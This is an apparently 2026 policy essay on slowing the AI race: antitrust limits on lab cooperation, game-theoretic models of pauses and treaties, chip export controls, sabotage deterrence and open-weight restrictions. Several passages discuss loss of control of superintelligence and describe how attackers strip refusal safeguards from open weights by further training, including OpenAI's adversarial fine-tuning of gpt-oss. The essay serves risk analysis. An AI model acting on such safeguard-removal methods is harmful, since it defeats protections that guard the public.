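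On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that can legally discuss how fast to release models might also discuss prices. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal one but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

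Existing law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Shared safety standards would probably be easier to defend under this test than an agreement on speed, but in Gan's model the agreement on speed produces most of the benefit.

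A law limiting every company's speed would largely avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't need to agree on a limit themselves. It would also deal with the temptation to break a voluntary promise. But an American law can't bind developers in other countries.

### If one country slows down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Nolan (2025) described the unusual range of signatories in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*. A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

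*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests this worry by adding a foreign rival to its takeoff model. The rival starts six months behind and advances mostly by copying the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leading country therefore has some time to pause, but not much.

The figures below are for a rival that races throughout. The middle column is for the case where the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone. The last column is for the case where the danger continues until both countries have completed it.

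| Policy in the leading country | Chance of global catastrophe | If danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Researchers may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

Two of these policies are counterproductive in the middle column. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but it delays development mostly near the end, when the models are most dangerous. The rival catches up at that stage, and its chance of causing the catastrophe rises sharply. The fixed split of compute works better because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff.

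In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a safety-case regime for the United States, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. Gan's figures of 75 and 40 per cent come from this group, which judged them to be the risks without and with such a regime. The cap resembles Gan's risk ceiling, so it might do much less good, or even harm, if a foreign rival were close behind. That would depend on when the cap slowed companies and how much safety research they did while they waited.

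The best common rule for American labs, cutting capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, would also let the foreign rival overtake them after about 14 months. If the leader is to stay ahead and safety research doesn't increase, the best constant share of compute for capability research in this model is 2.5 per cent, which leaves a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### Would rival states agree to stop?

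If two countries pause together and both keep their word, neither has to worry about the other catching up. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 per cent, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3 per cent. These figures again assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves the chance at 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

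Roussel and colleagues ask when such a moratorium would be in each country's own interest. Two states either pause or race. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, and C is how bad that would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. Suppose the countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and both know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence. Their formulas then give these results:

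- If C is below 1.6, both countries race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't.
- If C is above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

For a government that believes losing control would mean human extinction, C could easily be above 8.9. For one that expects a damaging but limited disaster, it may well be below 1.6. In most of the range between, the outcome depends on trust, so diplomacy and inspections could change it. If losing the race were less bad, with the loser keeping 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

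A large lead can make one country feel safe enough to pause, yet make a joint moratorium harder to reach. If a country is ahead by slightly more than its rival could gain by cutting corners, it is willing to pause once C is above about 1.4, but the weaker country sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing until C reaches 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public are increasingly worried. They cite the open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Concern has certainly grown, but a treaty would require much more than concern. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised both letters, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which they also cite, is no longer in force. Their model also has each country choose only once and assumes that the race ends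 when one of them builds superintelligence.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Gan finds that the longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors would have to detect a country that secretly restarted its research. Both countries keep adding chips for ordinary uses, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same gap faster. In the model, the rival needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it restarts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarts after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

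In his example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has w months in which to respond. Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / w = 0.383 / w

The inspectors need a rate of 0.032 at the start, when w is 12 months, and 0.067 after two years. But better inspections cost more, and in this example neither country gains enough from the agreement to pay for a rate above 0.056. The required rate reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when w is 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather let the agreement lapse than pay to enforce it.

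The date depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and verifying it, would extend the agreement to month 25.5 because cooperation would be worth more. A rival with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

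The inspections in this example might also be too weak to reassure a nervous government, because at the start they would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheating country in time. That is enough to make a country worse off on average if it cheats, but one that cheated anyway would usually succeed.

The most important result for treaty design is that growing compute shortens the time to respond. A treaty that also stopped the growth of data centres would prevent both this and an overhang, but it would be far more expensive because data centres also run the AI that people already use.

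### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). In this scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time to become confident in their systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

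Gan summarises the timetable. The two countries agree in 2029 not to race, continue developing AI under joint rules, and pause in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts. They resume in 2040. During the pause:

- each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres
- developers train models only in audited data centres
- research is open, so a company can't easily hide a dangerous breakthrough

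The newest computers would also be in places the other side could reach if the deal collapsed, so a country that broke the deal could lose the advantage it hoped to gain.

Plan A deals with several objections to the 2023 letter. Both leading countries stop, so neither gives up its position. The pause comes late, when safety researchers have very capable models to study. Counting chips makes it harder to hide a large training run, and open research shortens the delay that worried Fudenberg and Koh.

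Plan A's weak point is the length of its five-year pause. That is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, although he modelled a planned three-year pause without Plan A's other safeguards. If China has nearly as much compute as the United States by 2035, the time to respond will be even shorter. Inspectors would then need much cheaper methods, or the treaty would have to limit the growth of compute.

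The plan would also require two rival governments to inspect each other's most valuable technology, and people would have to interpret the findings. An unexplained gap in a chip count could be an accounting error or the first sign of a secret programme. A government could wreck the agreement by raising the alarm too readily, or lose most of its time to respond by waiting for proof.

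## Do export controls and national AI projects reduce risk?

Plan A would have the United States and China slow down together, but American policy in 2026 has mostly aimed to stay ahead. Many supporters of this policy care mainly about military or commercial strength, but there is also a safety argument for it. Only a country far ahead of its rivals can spend months testing and fixing its AI without losing its lead.

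### Having a lead and using it

A lead lowers the risk only if the leader is willing to use it up on safety work. In Gan's model with a foreign rival, the risk stayed very high when the leading country raced anyway, and fell sharply when that country stopped for a year to do safety research.

Governments may not be willing to do that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. An administration that drops safety rules to get ahead would have to change course once it was ahead, and the companies it had helped would probably object.

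The argument against seeking a lead is that it could provoke the rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American push for the lead could persuade Chinese leaders to start racing. In Armstrong's model, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than the hostility that comes with it.

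How a country gets its lead therefore matters. Using better security to keep spies away from American models preserves a lead without threatening anyone, while a programme whose stated goal is military dominance threatens every country outside it.

### How chip controls work

Export controls lengthen a lead by slowing the rival down. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs many of the best ones. Chips are easier to control than ideas because somebody has to make and ship them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence for which countries, and it can refuse to grant one. A developer short of chips can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many users.

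The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It has been less consistent about weaker chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China. Three months later it assured Nvidia that the company could resume shipping the H20, a processor designed to fit within US limits, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

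The new rules in 2026 mostly deal with ways around the ban, since a Chinese company can use a chip without importing it.

| Way around the ban | US rule in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy chips through a subsidiary outside China | The seller needs a licence if the ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China |
| Rent chips in another country's data centre | The data centre has to identify its end users |
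| Send chips to a third country and divert them | Sellers face extra licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |

The bureau confirmed the rule on subsidiaries on 31 May. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, though Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed. The other two rules came out on 16 November. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that they put much more scrutiny on third-party data centres, which sell computing power to other companies.

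The case of Megaspeed International shows why officials worry about these data centres. The Singapore-based company sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities are investigating whether it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

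Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill that would bring remote access under the export rules. Senators have proposed tracking chips after they are sold and making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

### Have the controls worked?

Chinese developers seem to be short of compute, which is the best sign that the controls have an effect. Anthropic has said they are short, although it competes with them and wants America to stay ahead. Chinese companies' use of rented chips in Malaysia also suggests a shortage, though renting abroad may sometimes just be cheaper.

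A compute gap could even help a treaty. In Gan's model of a joint pause, a rival with as much compute as the leader could cheat and catch up before anyone had time to respond. Both people who want a verified agreement and people who want to win therefore have a reason to limit chip sales.

The evidence from model quality is less encouraging, because the performance gap between Chinese and American frontier models narrowed while export controls were in force. The United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

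That doesn't prove the controls failed. Without them, Chinese models might have caught up completely or gone ahead. Chip limits don't stop Chinese developers from reading published research, training on American models' answers or learning to do more with fewer chips. Two countries whose models get similar test scores may also differ greatly in how many copies they can run, which matters more as AI does more of the research. And the rules have changed so often, with so many ways around them, that a clean before-and-after comparison isn't possible.

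Smuggling may make export controls do more harm than good. If China gets many of the chips anyway, the American lead barely grows, but Chinese leaders still see the United States trying to hold their country back.

Export controls also give China a reason to build up its own chip industry. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the controls halve China's compute for five years, after which the extra investment leaves it with 20 per cent more than it would otherwise have had. The controls would widen the lead over China if the most dangerous AI arrived within those five years, and narrow it if the AI arrived later. It is hard to know how much of China's chip investment is a response to the controls, because its government had already made producing semiconductors at home a national goal in 2015.

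Critics also fear that export controls will spoil talks about AI safety. The controls haven't stopped Trump and Xi Jinping from meeting. On the day the November rules came out, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to see Xi for the third time that year. But leaders can meet without discussing AI safety. In September, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute was still urging the United States to start detailed talks with China about AI risks, as Mauro reported in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

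There is clearer evidence that diplomacy can weaken the controls. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the export restrictions in the Megaspeed case to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

A national crash programme would lengthen the US lead over China by speeding up American AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the secret wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that democracies need to get superintelligence first because it will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.

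In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept two assumptions behind this argument to see where they lead. One is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a country trying to win the race would have to get past three dangers.

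The first danger is war. China and Russia rely on their nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A superintelligence that could defeat those weapons would leave them at America's mercy, so they would have good reason to attack the project before it finished, perhaps with a limited strike that they hoped wouldn't start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this:

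- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and America would have no reason to race either.
- The project might stay secret, but its data centres and electricity use would be very hard to hide.
- China might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would mean the race was close and America had no time to spare for safety.

Spying could also shrink or eliminate the project's lead, but if China can't steal the results, it has more reason to attack.

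The second danger is loss of control. A country could gain a decisive advantage before anyone else caught up only if its AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to check whether the methods for controlling it still worked. Losing control of an AI that could defeat the world's armies would be especially dangerous.

The third danger is that, even if the project keeps control of its AI, it could end the democracy it was meant to protect. The few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

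Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather not race, as long as it trusted the other not to. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p points from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better once p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so even fairly weak inspections might give each country enough confidence to hold back.

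But that figure assumes that winning alone is worth only 2. If a government valued it at 9, it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it valued winning alone above 10, it would race even against a rival it trusted completely. The argument therefore depends on how likely the winner is to survive, and an official who is confident in American engineers and institutions would value winning more highly.

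Another of their examples shows why a government might be tempted to build superintelligence without an agreement. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement could change that decision by reducing the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

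Katzke and Futerman may be too optimistic about inspections. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI, but companies now develop their most capable models partly for paying customers. Inspectors enforcing a rule against superintelligence would have to distinguish the next commercial model from a bid for military dominance, and both might begin with the same training run. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would be harder if developers could train a superintelligence in smaller data centres or spread the work across many sites.

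Rendall and colleagues describe three similar risks: being overtaken by a rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. In their account, war could start without anyone building superintelligence. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A state might also fear that AI will soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could stop even superintelligence from finding them, but a false fear of losing its weapons could still make a government quick to fire them in a crisis. Weaker states might even let AI control their launch decisions, much as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was meant to automate retaliation.

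### Does fear of a shared catastrophe stop a race?

Katzke and Futerman expect the dangers of superintelligence to hold governments back. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that these dangers make no difference once a race has begun.

In the model, two countries are each able to deploy a powerful AI. V is its value to the country that deploys first, π is the probability that it is safe, D is the harm that a catastrophe would do to each country, and I is the cost of deployment. If the second country gets nothing from a safe AI, the expected payoffs are:

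- First country to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second country: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country is first or second, so it cancels out when the country compares the two. The country deploys as soon as πV is larger than I, however bad a catastrophe would be.

Suppose that π is 0.5, D is 20, V is 10 and I is 1. The first country expects 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, and the second expects −10. Each would rather be first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 2 to 22. If D doubles to 40, the range becomes 2 to 42, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which countries would deploy AI that they expect to harm them.

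A country's confidence in its own safety work makes the problem worse. If D is 20 and a country thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 40 per cent, it would deploy solely to stop the rival from going first, even if the prize were worth nothing.

However, this result depends on a very pessimistic assumption. Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys now, which leaves out the case where both wait. Suppose that when one country waits, the other deploys with probability q, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting is then worth −10q, compared with −6 for deploying, so a country should rush only if it thinks q is above 60 per cent. If D is 40, q has to be above 80 per cent. The catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, so a worse one makes countries more cautious.

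Waiting could also make the AI safer, because π rises with the time spent on safety research in Tan's formula. If both countries waited until π reached 0.75, deploying first would be worth 7.5 − 5 − 1 = 1.5. The second country would expect −5, so it would still have a reason to rush.

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can still survive because its own weapons deter the enemy. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the stronger the deterrent. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide whether to race at all. In the model, the players can keep holding back if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

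The race is therefore as hopeless as Tan suggests only if each country is nearly certain that the other will deploy at the first opportunity. This is a good argument against a highly publicised crash programme, which would make the rival expect early deployment. Tan's analysis also gives some support to keeping a lead, because a leader that can verify its rival is far behind can ignore the race and wait until its AI is safe. But if the rival sees that the leader is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

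Sharing the gains could reduce that temptation. With the original numbers, giving the second country about 48 per cent of the prize would stop either country from deploying before it was worthwhile for the two combined. The hard part would be persuading a rival that the winner would share the prize.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A country that is behind could also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence based on this threat. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil its training runs and, if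 those fail, bomb its data centres.

The threat of sabotage is supposed to make actual sabotage unnecessary. A government that expects its project to fail has little reason to start it, and its rivals have less reason to rush because they don't have to win to be safe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this position because large data centres are vulnerable to sabotage. They suggest making it more stable by telling rivals which actions would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

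Deterrence works only if states can recognise a bid for dominance. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, which would make such a bid easier to recognise. But satellite images that reveal a data centre don't show what its computers are doing or how close the project is to success. A software breakthrough might not need a new building.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 1 in 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and spies flag 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless projects. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would then be harmless, so a state that attacked all of them would mostly be attacking ordinary commercial work.

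Even an attack on the right target could start a war. The attacker might intend a limited strike, but the other government would have to decide quickly whether more were coming. Covert sabotage is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it, and would then overestimate its own strength.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game that models a race to very powerful AI, in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. This is limited evidence, because players don't face the real costs of war and may be more willing to fight than a government would be. But it supports Barnett and Scher's view that a world relying on threats of sabotage has a high risk of war.

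The two sides of this debate often picture different kinds of sabotage. Corrupting a training run might delay a project by weeks without killing anyone, and could give both countries more time for safety research. Bombing a data centre is an act of war, so a policy that permitted only corrupting training runs would be much less likely to lead to escalation, but a determined government could repair the damage and carry on.

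### What national security practitioners think

With support from the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face became public. About 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government. The institute invited 350 people, mostly through professional networks. The sample probably leans towards people who already think AI is an important issue, and all the respondents are based in the United States.

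Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to name the highest chance of catastrophe they would tolerate for the sake of "the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership". About 35 per cent put the limit below 1 per cent, while 12 per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more. Another 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit.

The researchers compared these limits with each person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Among the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 45 per cent estimated a risk above their acceptable limit, 16 per cent in the same range and 39 per cent below it. IST combined the first two groups in its press release and reported that 61 per cent put the risk at or above their limit, but didn't mention that only 56 people were counted. The 61 per cent is about 34 people,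 or 31 per cent of the whole sample.

The survey asked for the total chance of a catastrophe, not how much American leadership adds to it, so the figure also doesn't show that these people want America to give up its lead. Someone could put the risk at 10 per cent, consider anything above 1 per cent unacceptable, and still believe the risk would be 15 per cent if China were ahead.

Only 10 per cent of respondents wanted to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would build. In written comments, several preferred that government and companies share information, rather than follow a "Manhattan Project" model that would make the government more dependent on a few firms. Respondents were almost evenly divided on speed and safety, with 32 per cent leaning towards safety, 29 per cent towards speed and 38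 per cent wanting a balance.

Fifty-four per cent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk. About 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed. But respondents rated international coordination the least effective of several ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. They may think that agreements are worth attempting but unlikely to hold.

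## Do limits on open model weights reduce risk?

Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use it without the chips needed to train it. A limit on open weights would prevent this, for instance by forbidding developers to publish the weights of models with certain dangerous capabilities. Researchers disagree about such limits because open weights help defenders as well as attackers, and make it harder for a few companies to control the technology.

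### What changes when the weights are public

A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account or repair a safeguard that fails. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, points out that the developer has much less power over copies that other people run. It also can't recall those copies.

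An open model's safeguards also have to be in the weights, because an attacker can run the model without the developer's filters. According to the 2026 essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the attacker can also weaken the safeguards in the weights by training the model further. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a deeper safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, but it can also be undone. The developers of Evo, an AI model for biology, left out harmful viral data, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users could add it back with extra training.

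On the other hand, outsiders can study an open model without the developer's permission. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, days before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the testers to a selection of their tests. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run whatever tests they like.

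In December, a software trade group told American lawmakers that businesses want open models partly because they are cheaper (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Krakovna (2016) made an older, political argument in *Clopen AI*, writing that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence and determine its values.

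Open weights spread that power less widely than they may seem to. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Publishing such a model mainly empowers companies, universities, governments and anyone who can rent a cluster of chips, including some criminals.

### What forecasters expect for biological risk

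The best-known estimates of what restrictions might achieve are about engineered disease. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of skill. They also estimated the risk, with and without safeguards, in two further scenarios where AI had enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

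| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario. Taken at face value, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average, a large benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of closed models.

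But the 0.4 per cent is for three safeguards together:

- Frontier developers have to keep their weights closed.
- They also protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.
- Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

The institute mentions only the last two in its list of key findings, so a reader could miss that closed weights were included. An expert who expected nearly all of the reduction in risk to come from screening could give the same answer as one who expected more of it to come from closed weights. Combining closed weights with jailbreak protection makes sense, since users can strip the protection from an open model, but it means that the 0.4 per cent is not an estimate of what closed weights would achieve alone.

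DNA-synthesis screening works whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical genetic material, and companies make it to order. A proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center would require screening of every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), checks on customers, and a central system to spot people who split a dangerous sequence across several orders. CSIS warns that screening against a list of dangerous sequences will probably miss future threats from AI. A newly designed sequence might not resemble anything on the list. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from the same year that calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

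### How good the forecasters were

The institute measured people's beliefs about the effects of safeguards, not the effects themselves. Two later results show that such beliefs can be far off in either direction.

Most of the experts surveyed thought AI would not match the top virology team on the written test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

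*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a real laboratory. In the experiment, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, including some models without their biological safeguards.

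| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They put the risk at 0.7 per cent when asked to imagine a future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent.

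The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from closed weights, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and experienced biologists may get more out of them than novices do. But the 0.85-point benefit applies only if AI can already help half of non-experts make influenza virus, and restricting AI would reduce risk very little if AI adds little danger.

OpenAI made a similar argument about marginal risk when it prepared to publish gpt-oss, an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers modified the model as a well-funded attacker might. They trained it not to refuse, taught it to use a web browser, and gave it extra data on debugging laboratory procedures. The modified model scored about the same as existing open models on most of the biology tests, and worse than human experts at debugging procedures. This is a good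 way to estimate how much risk one release adds, and other developers could copy it. But small increases can add up over many releases, as they can when safety frameworks measure risk relative to competitors.

### Would complete openness stop the race?

Openness can also affect risks other than misuse. In Gan's model, it could greatly reduce the danger from racing if every lab published its capability findings at once. All the labs would then share one frontier, which would remove the two forces that make them race.

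1. The prize would stop rewarding speed. A lab's discovery would move its rivals forward as much as itself, so with three labs, each would have a one in three chance of commercial leadership whatever it did.
2. Each lab would take account of all the danger it adds. A lab with its own separate project gets the full benefit of finishing a month sooner but counts only a third of the added danger. On a shared frontier, it can finish a month sooner only by bringing everyone forward a month, and it counts all the danger of doing so.

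In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided together. Without the reward for speed, that multiple would fall to three. On a shared frontier, each lab requires no more than the labs would together, so they slow to the coordinated pace, cutting capability research from 50 to 0.06 per cent of their compute without anyone setting a limit on speed.

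Gan presents this as an ideal case and gives three reasons why real releases fall short of it. The first is delay. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead. Under Gan's formula for the prize, a lab with that lead over two evenly matched rivals wins 44 per cent of the time, so it again has a reason to hurry.

Labs also keep some of their research private. Published weights let people run a model but don't fully reveal how the developer made it. Maier notes that Moonshot's announcement of its latest open model gave no information on changes to the architecture, the training data or the compute. A rule requiring labs to publish weights would therefore be much weaker than one requiring them to publish findings. Even the stronger rule would need enforcement, because a lab that held back one important discovery could get ahead of everyone else.

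Finally, Gan doesn't account in this model for published findings reaching foreign rivals. In his separate two-country model, the leading country has time to pause because its rival needs months to catch up. Publishing everything would remove most of that time. Labs could share findings only within their own country, but that would require limiting foreign access.

Gan's model also covers only the danger of misalignment at the labs. It doesn't include a criminal who downloads the results, so even perfect openness could reduce the risk of losing control while raising the risk of misuse.

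### Bostrom's opposite conclusion

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to make a race worse. Sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The leader might then lose the race if it used any safety method that caused a delay or limited performance. Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good for society, and that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in the long run too.

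Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly because they consider different amounts of openness. In Bostrom's analysis, openness brings competitors closer together, but one of them can still win. In Gan's ideal case, nobody can get ahead.

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if partial openness cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.05, with enmity still at 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. Partial openness could therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or full publication. The two models differ too much to show where the danger would peak, but today's releases are clearly partial, so Bostrom's worry is the more relevant one for now.

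### Kimi K3.1 Pro

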